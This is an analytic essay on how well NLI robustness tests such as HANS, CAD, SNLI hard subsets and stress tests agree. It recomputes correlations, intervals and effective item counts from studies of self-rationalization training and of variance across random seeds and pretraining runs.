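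On this reading, a true correlation of 0.27 would not count against HANS or CAD, but neither could replace the other, and an average of the two would depend on weights that someone has to choose and justify. Under the common-cause reading, they would not be much more interchangeable. If both tests were equally good indicators of a single robustness, each would correlate with it at √0.27, or 0.52, and would share only 27% of its variance with the property it is meant to measure.

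The correlation between two metrics may also depend on which models are compared. Pretraining varies a great deal between models and could raise or lower all their robustness scores together, which would make robustness look like a single underlying factor. But a baseline and the same model trained with a method aimed at one shortcut have the same pretraining, so one score can change without the others.

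## How one training method's effects on different metrics correlate

The correlation of 0.27 comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether they learned to explain their answers. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross, Matthew Peters and Ana Marasović trained more than 700 models to test whether learning to write explanations makes a model rely less on spurious correlations. They then correlated the method's effects on different metrics to see how well a few metrics indicate its overall effect on robustness.

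### Training models to explain their answers

A self-rationalizing model writes a label followed by a short explanation in ordinary English. In one example, the premise is "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and the hypothesis is "The family is sitting down for dinner". The baseline learns to write only "contradiction", while the self-rationalizing model also learns to explain that the family cannot do both at once. The training explanations come from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human-written explanations of the correct labels. Because the model writes the label first, its explanation cannot influence that label, so any effect on the scores must come from training.

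Ross and colleagues used six pretrained language models from three families: BART-base (140 million parameters), T5-base (220 million), GPT2-medium (345 million), BART-large (400 million), T5-large (770 million) and GPT2-large (774 million). The standard T5 models had already been trained on all of SNLI, so they used versions that had not. They trained each model on 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples, with five random seeds, once with explanations and once without. This gave 36 evaluation settings, 180 pairs of runs and 360 trained models. They trained another 360 in a parallel experiment on commonsense question answering, with three amounts of data and ten seeds. That task has no equivalent of HANS or CAD, so the correlations cover only NLI.

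The researchers trained the self-rationalizing models on each example twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and the explanation, because this had worked better in early trials. For both kinds of model, they chose the checkpoint that predicted labels best on ordinary SNLI validation examples, without using any robustness test.

They measured accuracy on the SNLI test set (in-domain), HANS, CAD, and two hard subsets of the SNLI test set. One of these, the "hypothesis-only subset", is the hard subset that Gururangan and colleagues published. The hypothesis-only classifier in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) was less accurate than the one Gururangan and colleagues used (61.6% compared with 67%), so it would have produced a larger subset.

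Ross and colleagues used a statistical test to build the second subset, called the "cue subset" here. They searched the SNLI training data for features that occur with one label more often than chance would allow and found 3,496. Nearly all are single words, but the strongest by far is high word overlap, meaning that at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. An item belongs to the cue subset if it contains such features and they all point to a wrong label. Only 333 of the roughly 10,000 test items qualify. The matching easy subset, where all the features point to the right label, has only 76 items. The last metric is the gap between accuracy on the easy subset and accuracy on the cue subset. A smaller gap suggests less reliance on shortcuts, but the gap is noisy because a single item changes accuracy on the easy subset by 1.3 points.

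### The published correlations

Ross and colleagues took the training effect of self-rationalization on each metric in every setting and computed Pearson's correlation between the effects on each pair of metrics. Correlations between raw scores would partly reflect the amount of training data, because more data raises most scores. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the BART-base baseline rose from 57.8% to 73.1% on CAD and from 51.3% to 55.9% on HANS. Subtracting the baseline in each setting removes this shared rise.

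| | In-domain accuracy | CAD | HANS | Hypothesis-only subset | Cue subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 0.708 | | | | |
| HANS | 0.561 | 0.271 | | | |
| Hypothesis-only subset | 0.888 | 0.714 | 0.449 | | |
| Cue subset | 0.763 | 0.505 | 0.623 | 0.784 | |
| Easy–hard gap | −0.496 | −0.316 | −0.365 | −0.598 | −0.821 |

The correlation between HANS and CAD, 0.271, is the lowest in the table. Ross and colleagues took it to suggest that performance on out-of-domain tests "does not straightforwardly reflect all aspects of robustness". The hard subsets correlate more strongly with the two challenge sets; the lowest of those four correlations is 0.449, between HANS and the hypothesis-only subset. The researchers also pointed out that in-domain accuracy correlates with some robustness metrics at only 0.496 in magnitude. They concluded that explanations affect robustness in ways beyond helping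 or hurting task performance.

That last conclusion is plausible, but 0.496 is weak support for it because it involves the easy–hard gap, which is noisy enough to lower any correlation. Some of the strong correlations are partly due to overlap between the metrics. The hypothesis-only subset makes up about a third of the SNLI test set, which helps explain the 0.888, and accuracy on the cue subset is one of the two terms in the gap, which helps explain the −0.821.

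The middle of the table is more informative about what the tests measure. CAD, which mainly targets cues in the hypothesis, correlates more strongly with the hypothesis-only subset (0.714) than with the cue subset (0.505). HANS, which targets word overlap, the strongest of the features behind the cue subset, correlates more strongly with the cue subset (0.623) than with the hypothesis-only subset (0.449). We would expect this pattern if the method affects reliance on overlap differently from reliance on hypothesis cues. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives p-values of about 0.01 for CAD's difference and 0.06 for HANS's, generously assuming 36 independent settings.

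Format also matters. The two hard subsets correlate at 0.784, more than either does with the challenge set that targets a similar shortcut. The subsets come from the same test set, share many cues and probably share some items, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of format. Still, the results do not meet Campbell and Fiske's stricter requirement that tests of one trait in different formats should agree better than tests of different traits in one format.

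The published coefficients also allow a check on the role of in-domain accuracy. (The partial correlations that follow, and the remaining correlations, intervals and variances in this discussion, are new calculations from the published numbers. Ross and colleagues do not report them.) The effects on CAD and HANS correlate with the effect on in-domain accuracy at 0.708 and 0.561. If that were their only link, they would correlate with each other at 0.708 × 0.561 = 0.397, which is more than the observed 0.271. The partial correlation is therefore negative:

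(0.271 − 0.397) / √[(1 − 0.708²) × (1 − 0.561²)] = −0.126 / 0.585 = −0.22.

With 36 independent settings, the correlation's 95% interval would run from −0.51 to 0.13, so this does not prove that gains on one test come at the expense of the other. There is also no sign of a shared robustness effect after adjusting for the change in ordinary accuracy. With the same adjustment, the correlation is 0.26 between CAD and the hypothesis-only subset and 0.36 between HANS and the cue subset, while the correlations for the two mismatched pairs fall to −0.08 (CAD and the cue subset) and −0.13 (HANS and the hypothesis-only subset).

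### How precise the 0.27 is

Ross and colleagues write that they aggregated the effects over all evaluation settings, but they don't say whether each setting contributes one average or five separate runs. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval that includes zero for 36 averages (−0.06 to 0.55) but excludes it for 180 runs (0.13 to 0.40).

The published correlations were most likely computed from 36 averages rather than from separate runs, so the wider interval applies. The paper's bar chart gives the average effect for most settings, omitting only values below about 0.5 points on CAD and 1 point on HANS. If the missing values are counted as zero, the 36 averages give a correlation of 0.26 between HANS and CAD (published as 0.27), 0.41 between HANS and the hypothesis-only subset (published as 0.45), and 0.70 between CAD and the hypothesis-only subset (published as 0.71). Separate runs would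 probably have given different correlations, because they would have included much more random variation between seeds.

Even that interval is too narrow, because each model contributes six settings and these are not independent. A model that does badly on HANS after learning from 5,000 explanations tends to do badly after learning from 10,000. In the reconstructed data, differences between the models account for roughly 65% of the variance in the effects on HANS and 26% of the variance in the effects on CAD. For groups of m settings, an approximate correction divides the number of settings by 1 + (m − 1) × (the product of these two shares):

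36 / (1 + 5 × 0.65 × 0.26) ≈ 20.

With twenty independent settings, the interval would be about −0.19 to 0.64. The shares are rough because there are only six models, but the data are compatible with a true correlation of either zero or 0.6. They are not compatible with one close to 1 unless noise in the effects has greatly lowered the observed correlation.

The grouping also hides two different relations. When each model's effects are averaged over the six amounts of data, the averages for CAD and HANS correlate at about 0.74 across the six models. GPT2-large gained on both tests (0.7 points on CAD and 2.5 on HANS), while T5-base lost on both (0.3 and 2.6). Within a single model, where only the amount of training data varies, the correlation is about −0.20. T5-base had its largest gain on CAD, 1.5 points, in the same setting as its largest loss on HANS, 4.6 points. GPT2-large had its largest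 gain on HANS, 3.4 points, at 100,000 examples, where it lost 0.6 points on CAD. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero, given so few models and so many small values that have to be guessed. CAD results might help predict which models will benefit on HANS, but they might not help in choosing the amount of training data for one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives overall correlations from 0.23 to 0.29, so the overall figure does not depend on any one model.

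Much of the variation in the HANS effects comes from the test's 50% floor. Of the 36 baselines, 31 scored below 56%. Training with explanations lowered T5-base's score by 2.2 to 4.6 points in the five settings with up to 50,000 examples, but the resulting scores were all between 50.1% and 50.8%, so the size of the loss depended mainly on the baseline. The effects on CAD are not limited in this way, because even the weakest baseline scored 48.8%, well above the 34.6% that a constant answer would get.

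A low baseline also affects one of the study's findings about model size. Ross and colleagues report that larger models within a family benefit more from explanations, or suffer less. With 1,000 examples, T5-base lost 4.6 points on HANS and T5-large lost only 1.1. But T5-base started at 55.2% and T5-large at 51.5%, and both ended between 50% and 51%, so T5-large had less accuracy to lose.

### Real and shuffled explanations

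To test whether the content of the explanations matters, Ross and colleagues shuffled them among the training examples so that they no longer matched their pairs. If real explanations help only because the extra writing task prevents overfitting, shuffled ones should help too. The researchers tested four models with 1,000 training examples. The table gives the average effect over five seeds, in points, with its standard error.

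| Model and explanations | HANS | CAD | Cue subset | Hypothesis-only subset | In-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, real | +0.96 ± 0.62 | +1.04 ± 0.63 | +1.41 ± 0.46 | −0.18 ± 0.38 | +0.21 ± 0.18 |
| BART-base, shuffled | −0.21 ± 0.39 | −5.60 ± 1.11 | −4.40 ± 1.52 | −5.60 ± 1.05 | −4.71 ± 0.83 |
| GPT2-medium, real | +1.42 ± 0.27 | +0.80 ± 0.73 | +3.61 ± 2.16 | +0.59 ± 1.07 | +1.12 ± 0.66 |
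| GPT2-medium, shuffled | +0.96 ± 0.55 | −2.45 ± 0.95 | 0.00 ± 3.09 | −3.72 ± 1.46 | −1.97 ± 0.75 |
| BART-large, real | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | +1.05 ± 0.21 |
| BART-large, shuffled | +0.86 ± 0.52 | −2.11 ± 0.45 | −2.51 ± 1.60 | −1.81 ± 0.50 | −0.59 ± 0.37 |
| T5-large, real | −1.13 ± 0.17 | +0.62 ± 0.48 | −0.42 ± 1.11 | −0.10 ± 0.40 | +0.26 ± 0.21 |
| T5-large, shuffled | +3.02 ± 0.98 | −0.23 ± 0.18 | −2.62 ± 1.25 | −0.75 ± 0.70 | −0.67 ± 0.41 |

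The effects on CAD and HANS correlate at 0.16 across the eight pairs, which seems in line with the main result. Removing a single row, BART-base with shuffled explanations, where the CAD score fell by 5.6 points, changes the correlation to −0.18. With only eight pairs, the 95% interval around 0.16 runs from −0.61 to 0.78.

Pooling real and shuffled explanations also mixes two comparisons. Averaged over the four models, real explanations changed CAD by +1.05 and HANS by +0.42, while shuffled ones changed CAD by −2.60 and HANS by +1.16. Shuffling made the average effect worse on CAD and better on HANS, which lowers the pooled correlation. Among the four shuffled rows alone, the correlation is 0.92, because the models that lost least on CAD gained most on HANS. Among the four real rows, it is 0.26. Four points are far too few for either correlation to be reliable, but the difference between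 them shows how much the correlation depends on which effects one pools.

Noise particularly limits what can be concluded about training with real explanations. Its effects on CAD for the four models range from 0.62 to 1.75 points, with a variance of 0.25. The average squared standard error, which estimates the variance due to random seeds alone, is 0.32. The true effect on CAD may therefore be the same for all four models, in which case the measured effects have no reliability and their correlation with any other metric is meaningless. The effects on HANS differ measurably, with a variance of 1.23 against an error variance of 0.13. However, all four HANS baselines lie between 50% and 53%, so these effects mostly describe how far each model rose above the floor of about 50% or fell back to it.

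Across all 36 settings, noise is a smaller problem. The reconstructed effects have a variance of about 0.66 on CAD and 4.3 on HANS. If the error variances at 1,000 examples (0.32 for CAD and 0.13 for HANS) applied to every setting, the reliabilities would be about 0.5 and 0.97. Correcting for attenuation would then raise the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.38. This rough estimate suggests that noise alone does not explain why the effects on HANS and CAD agree so poorly.

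The metrics disagree most clearly for T5-large trained with shuffled explanations, which belong to other examples. Its HANS score rose by 3.0 points, while its averages on in-domain accuracy, CAD and both hard subsets fell. Real explanations lowered its HANS score by 1.1 points, so someone using only HANS would choose shuffled explanations over real ones for this model.

All five changes exceed their standard errors. Ross and colleagues use this threshold to mark a bar in their charts as an improvement or a degradation, but with five seeds, a true effect of zero would pass it more than a third of the time. To be significant at the 5% level, an average over five runs has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Only the gain on HANS, at 3.1 times, meets this threshold. The losses are 2.1 times their standard error on the cue subset, 1.6 times for in-domain accuracy, 1.3 times on CAD and 1.1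 times on the hypothesis-only subset. So the gain on HANS is probably real. Each loss could be due to chance, but because all four changes are in the same direction, it is less likely that shuffled explanations did no harm at all.

The gain on HANS is still hard to interpret. Answering "non-entailment" more often at random would not have raised the total, so the model must have switched to that answer more often on items where it was correct than on items where it was wrong. The model may have learned to pay more attention to word order. Or it may have become less inclined to answer "entailment" in general, which exposed a small difference in confidence between the two kinds of item that the baseline already had. Separate scores for the two halves of HANS would help distinguish these cases, but the study reports only the total.

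On HANS, shuffled explanations clearly led to better robustness than real ones only in T5-large. They did worse than real ones in BART-base and GPT2-medium, and in BART-large they did better by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of the shuffled effect. The exception for HANS is therefore narrower than Ross and colleagues suggest when they write that shuffled explanations lead to worse robustness than real ones except on HANS, and that the four models show similar trends.

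For the other metrics, the conclusion that the explanations' content matters is well supported. Shuffled explanations lowered the average on CAD in all four models, by more than four standard errors in BART-base and BART-large. The experiments on commonsense question answering also support this conclusion for BART-large. With 1,000 examples, explanations of why the right answer is right raised its in-domain accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. The second kind is longer, but cutting it to the same maximum length did not help. But GPT2-medium gained 0.9 points from explanations of why the other answers are wrong, so the best content may differ between models.

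### How far the verdict on explanations depends on the metric

Ross and colleagues conclude that self-rationalization can improve robustness when training data is scarce but tends to increase reliance on spurious correlations when data is plentiful. They warn that "explainability can come at the cost of robustness". How well their results support this conclusion depends on the metric.

With 1,000 training examples, explanations improved all six models on CAD, by 0.6 to 1.8 points, but on HANS GPT2-large gained 2.1 points and T5-base lost 4.6. With 100,000 examples, no model gained enough on the two hard subsets for the chart to print the number, while BART-base lost 2.8 points on the cue subset and T5-base lost 1.7. On HANS, however, GPT2-medium, BART-large and GPT2-large gained 1.5, 2.4 and 3.4 points, and BART-base lost 1.8. Ross and colleagues report that explanations lowered the HANS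 scores of both T5 models at every amount of data, although the losses at 100,000 examples were too small for the chart to print. Researchers who tested robustness only with HANS could therefore have concluded that explanations help half of these models when data is plentiful, while those who used only the hard subsets would have found no clear benefit for any of them.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reported a more favourable result in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted shortcuts in the training data instead of relying on those already there. For each of four classification tasks, they selected 1,000 training examples so that a feature such as the present tense or a plural first noun occurred with only one of the two labels. They then tested the models on data without this link. On a two-label version of e-SNLI, GPT-3's accuracy fell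 by an average of 20.3 points when it was trained on labels alone and by 4.9 points when it was also trained on explanations.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments of Ludan and colleagues, the model writes the explanation before the label, so the explanation can influence the answer. The benefit shrank in models smaller than the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as GPT2-large. Explanations did not raise accuracy on the test data for BART-base or a T5 model of 220 million parameters, sizes that Ross and colleagues also tested. Explanations also helped little when shortcuts were weak. On e-SNLI with one planted feature, they improved accuracy only when the correlation between feature and label in the training data exceeded about 0.8. Without a planted feature, they lowered GPT-3's accuracy on that task by 2.4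 points. Natural shortcuts are usually weaker than planted ones, though far more numerous, so a large effect on a planted shortcut does not necessarily predict an effect on HANS or CAD.

Ludan and colleagues also tried irrelevant explanations, taken from other examples with the same label. On two tasks, these raised accuracy under planted shortcuts by an average of 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for real explanations. The restriction to the same label may matter because the wording of an e-SNLI explanation often reveals its label ("cannot simultaneously be"), and swapping explanations within a label preserves that link. Ross and colleagues mention no such restriction. If they shuffled across labels, they also trained their models on explanations that contradicted the preceding label, which could account for some of the harm they found on CAD.

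In this experiment, too, two metrics appear to disagree, because one of them averages positive and negative correlations that partly cancel. Besides accuracy, Ludan and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's predictions and the planted feature, where a value near zero means that the model ignores the feature. On e-SNLI this averaged 0.43 with labels alone, 0.19 with real explanations and 0.13 with irrelevant ones, which makes irrelevant explanations look best. Their average is low because it combines 0.38, 0.32 and −0.30 for three planted features. A model with a correlation of −0.30 still depends on the feature, or on something related to it, in the wrong direction. Averaging the magnitudes gives 0.34 for irrelevant explanations, between the other two, and the metric no longer disagrees with accuracy.

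Later work on step-by-step reasoning ran into the same difficulty when models were trained on irrelevant text. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), small models trained on search steps from other mazes solved mazes as well as models trained on the correct steps, or better, and the difference was most striking on mazes unlike those in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the swap with grade-school mathematics. The model trained on swapped steps still solved 82% of problems like those in its training data, although the steps it wrote out always belonged to another problem. On problems that needed longer chains of reasoning, however, models trained on correct steps did far better. Whether the content of an explanation matters can thus depend on the task and on how the test items differ from the training data, much as the verdict for T5-large depends on whether it is tested on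 HANS or the hard subsets.

Written reasoning can also deteriorate if the training data allows a shortcut, even while one measure of its quality improves. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about what characters in a story believe, on a dataset with an easy shortcut. Another language model rated the reasoning out of 10. With training, the score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while the score for faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8, apparently because a model that already has the answer writes little and so invents little.

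Changing the explanation dataset a model learns from can likewise move two NLI tests in opposite directions. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) trained T5-large to explain its answers on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations come from GPT-3. The paper reports macro F1, an average over the labels that combines how many items of each label the model finds with how often its predictions of that label are right. Replacing e-SNLI with e-FEVER raised the score on SICK, a set of sentence pairs drawn largely from image captions, from 58.5 to 78.8, but lowered the score on HANS from 58.2 to 43.3. For OLMo-7B, a model about ten times as large that learned from 128 examples per label, the same replacement raised both scores, by 9.7 points on SICK and 14.2 on HANS. Yang and colleagues did not train versions without explanations, so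 their results cannot confirm or refute the verdict on self-rationalization itself. The two datasets also differ in their sentences. Still, the same change of training data raised the SICK score for both models but the HANS score for only one, so a researcher with only one of those models would get the wrong idea of how gains on the two tests relate.

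## Repeated runs and successive checkpoints of the same model

T5-large and OLMo-7B differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the gains on SICK and HANS diverge. Researchers can hold all three fixed by training one model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and comparing the finished models. They can also test a single run at successive checkpoints.

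Finished runs of the same model usually have almost the same in-domain accuracy, so differences in general ability probably explain little of any correlation between their scores on two challenge sets. The cause is probably narrower, such as how much each run relies on a shortcut. Across checkpoints, however, most scores rise during training, so correlations need to be adjusted for in-domain accuracy.

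### A hundred runs with the same MNLI accuracy

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on MNLI. All the copies started from the same weights, which had been pretrained on general text. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

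On the matched MNLI development set, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. Of the 9,815 items, there were 6,526 that all 100 runs got right and 526 that all 100 got wrong.

All the runs again had similar, nearly perfect accuracy on the entailed half of HANS. They differed widely on the non-entailed half, mainly on the lexical overlap items. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed items in percent.

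| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
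| Subsequence, all | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

One run never recognised that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", while another got two thirds of such items right. Their MNLI scores barely reflected this difference.

McCoy and colleagues do not report correlations between the parts of HANS, but their standard deviations allow an estimate. The lexical overlap score is the average of the five types listed under it. If the five varied independently between runs, the standard deviation of their average would be

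√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 = 6.4 points.

If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 13, the average of the five. It is actually 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between the types (rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 0.65 to 1). So a run that handles swapped subjects and objects well also tends to handle relative clauses and conjunctions well, and across seeds these parts of HANS seem to measure mostly the same thing.

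The runs may differ in how much they use word order, or in how likely they are to predict "entailment" whenever the words match. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap items stayed between 93% and 98%, so every run rejected few valid inferences. This favours the word-order explanation, but a run could also have become less likely to predict "entailment" for all items with matching words and still have given the valid inferences a high enough probability to accept them.

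HANS has six equal groups of items, one entailed and one non-entailed for each heuristic. Based on the table, if these groups varied independently across seeds, the non-entailed lexical overlap items would account for about 87% of the variance in the overall score. A correlation across seeds between HANS and another test therefore mostly reflects performance on these 5,000 items. It provides little information about the subsequence heuristic, which misled nearly every run nearly every time.

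### How 30,000 items can amount to about 130

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, examined why scores on some tests vary much more between seeds than scores on others. They trained several models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI combined. The smaller version of BERT averaged 84.7% on matched MNLI, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and 62.3% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 1.51. The larger versions of BERT and of its successors RoBERTa and XLNet had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points on HANS. ESIM, an older kind of network, had a standard deviation of only 0.15, but it averaged 49.9%, so the 50% floor probably explains its stability.

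A larger test should give a steadier score, and HANS has three times as many items as the MNLI development set. The variance of an accuracy score explains why HANS is less steady. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the average of the Cᵢ over N items, and its variance between runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of different items. The first term shrinks as the test grows. The second does not, because the number of pairs grows almost as fast as N². If a run tends to get whole groups of items right or wrong together, their covariances are positive, and adding more items of the same kind does not average them out.

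Templates create such groups. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between individual items, they were uniformly low for MNLI, but for HANS they formed clear blocks that matched its templates. Items from different templates can also be correlated. The pair with the highest covariance for BERT combined a valid inference from "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" to "The author encouraged the lawyer" with an invalid one from "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" to "The senators supported the manager". Their covariance was 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, which means that five runs got both items right and the other five got both wrong. Since the two items have different labels, a simple bias towards one label cannot explain this.

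For BERT on HANS, the first term of the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.10 points, compared with the actual 1.51. A useful way to express the difference is the number of independent items that would produce the same variance:

30,000 × 0.10² / 1.51² ≈ 130.

The table applies this calculation to several of the tests that Zhou and colleagues used, though they do not make the calculation. The last three are stress tests that Naik and colleagues made in 2018, largely by altering MNLI items.

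| Test | Items | Standard deviation between runs | If items were independent | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 5,500 |
| SNLI hard subset | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1,800 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 130 |
| Word overlap stress test | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 440 |
| Spelling stress test | 8,243 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 5,100 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 60 |

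Even small correlations between items can reduce the equivalent number of independent items this much. If all items had equal variance and every pair had the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number would be N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For HANS, a ρ of 0.0076 gives the observed 130. Generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 132. The hard subset of SNLI has about a ninth as many items as HANS but carries far more independent information, because crowd workers wrote its sentences one at a time.

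This shared variation is noise to someone evaluating a training method, because another seed would have given another score, and only more runs can reduce it. Someone comparing ten finished models, however, wants to detect it. Independent item noise makes up only 0.4% of the variance in HANS scores between these runs, so testing the ten models on new sentences from the same templates would produce almost the same ranking. If HANS correlates weakly with another test across seeds, the cause is therefore not too few HANS items, though different templates might have produced a different ranking.

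### Correlations between stress tests across seeds

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) correlated such tests over finished runs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate in-domain but behave differently elsewhere. For NLI, they pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model on MNLI 20 times, again changing only the seeds. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI. They then tested the models on HANS and on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, most of which have matched and mismatched versions.

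The table gives Spearman correlations over the 100 models, using the matched versions where there are two. The last column is a new calculation from the published F statistics, which compare variation between the five pretraining runs with variation among models from the same pretraining run.

| Test | Correlation with MNLI accuracy | Correlation with HANS | Share of variance due to the pretraining seed |
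|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.05 | 0.0 | 42% |
| Length mismatch | 0.33 | 0.0 | 16% |
| Negation | 0.17 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 | −0.1 | 55% |
| Word overlap | 0.08 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 | 0.0 | 36% |
| HANS | 0.07 | | 16% |

HANS barely correlates with any of the other tests, and general ability does almost nothing to raise or lower these correlations. HANS correlates with MNLI accuracy at 0.07, and the mismatched spelling test, the stress test most closely tied to MNLI accuracy, correlates with it at 0.43. If MNLI accuracy were the only link between HANS and the spelling test, they would correlate at 0.07 × 0.43 = 0.03. MNLI accuracy is a noisy measure of quality when it varies by only a point. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, independent item noise accounts for a little over half of its variance between BERT runs. Correcting for this noise would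 raise the 0.07 only to about 0.1.

The highest correlations that D'Amour and colleagues discuss are between versions of the same test. The matched and mismatched spelling tests correlate at 0.8, as do the two antonym tests. These correlations indicate how reliable each test is, because its two versions make the same kind of change to different sentences. The two versions of the length test correlate at only 0.3, so the test's lack of correlation with HANS is weak evidence about what either measures. The zero correlation between HANS and the antonym test is more informative, because both tests rank the models consistently.

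Of these tests, HANS and the word overlap stress test should be the most likely to agree, because they check for the two opposite errors that reliance on overlap can cause, but their scores correlate at 0.2. Models from the same pretraining run resemble each other, so for this pair the 100 models provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.08 to 0.45. A general bias towards predicting "entailment" could be hiding a stronger relation, because it pushes the two scores in opposite directions.

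By contrast, the word overlap and negation tests, both made by altering MNLI items, correlate at 0.4 to 0.5 although they target different weaknesses. As with the hard subsets and challenge sets in the self-rationalization study, results agree more closely between tests built from the same source than between tests that target the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that runs can differ along many separate dimensions. The correlations support this for HANS, but the negation test also correlates at 0.3 to 0.4 with the spelling tests and at 0.3 with numerical reasoning, so results on some of the other tests probably share a cause.

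The tests did not include CAD or a contrast set. The correlations between HANS and the stress tests are in the same low range as the 0.27 correlation between training effects on HANS and CAD, but that does not make 0.2 or 0.27 a fixed property of HANS, because seeds vary the chance elements of training, while learning from explanations changes the training method.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

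Most experiments with repeated runs start from one published set of pretrained weights, so they leave out variation from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues included it but used only five pretraining runs, so the shares in the table are rough. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained the same model 278 times, which was feasible because the model was tiny and the task was artificial. The task involved geometry rather than NLI, which limits what the results can show about HANS.

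The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, never with its coordinates, so a model had to work out the map from the statements. The model was then fine-tuned to calculate the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The in-domain test used new examples of the same kind, and the generalization test mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

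The 278 models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 exceeded 20.5%, the threshold Yang and Park use for counting a score as generalization. In-domain accuracy had a median of 89%, and its correlation with generalization was 0.51 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.59). It therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance in generalization, far more than MNLI accuracy does for HANS. Even so, many models that failed on mixed examples had in-domain accuracy as high as that of models that succeeded.

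To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in generalization, but they had chosen the seven models to cover the full range from bad to excellent, which exaggerates the differences between pretraining runs. A second experiment, with 43 randomly chosen pretrained models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, gave a better estimate of 73.6%. The shares in the data of D'Amour and colleagues are well below this, ranging from 16% for HANS to 55% for the spelling test, so how much the choice of pretrained weights determines generalization evidently depends on the test.

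The differences between pretraining runs reflected more than measurement noise. Yang and Park took two models that generalized badly and trained each to reproduce the activations in one layer of a model that generalized well. Their accuracy on mixed examples rose from below 10% to about 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead brought no gain. A similar transfer worked in Pythia, a family of language models available in ten pretraining runs per size, on questions that require combining two learned facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these questions had ranged across runs from 21% to 32% in the smaller size and from 30% to 54% in the larger.

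Although the experiment is large, it cannot show whether two robustness tests agree. Its generalization score is an average over four kinds of mixed example. The groups of good and bad models rank in the same order on all four, but the researchers formed those groups using the average, so some agreement was inevitable. The score is also the highest that a model reached at any point in fine-tuning, and someone using only in-domain accuracy could not have identified that checkpoint.

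The result does matter for training effects. Ross and colleagues used five fine-tuning seeds but only one set of pretrained weights for each of their six models. Differences between those models accounted for roughly 65% of the variance in the effects on HANS, and some of that variance could come from chance in each model's pretraining rather than from its size or architecture.

### Checkpoints of a single run

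Zhou and colleagues also report correlations between tests, calculated across the checkpoints of each run rather than across seeds. They saved 117 checkpoints for each of the ten BERT runs, computed the Spearman correlation between scores on two tests over those checkpoints, and averaged the ten results. Scores on the matched and mismatched MNLI sets and SNLI correlated with each other at more than 0.95. Many of the correlations between these three sets and the challenge sets were low, especially with the word overlap and numerical stress tests.

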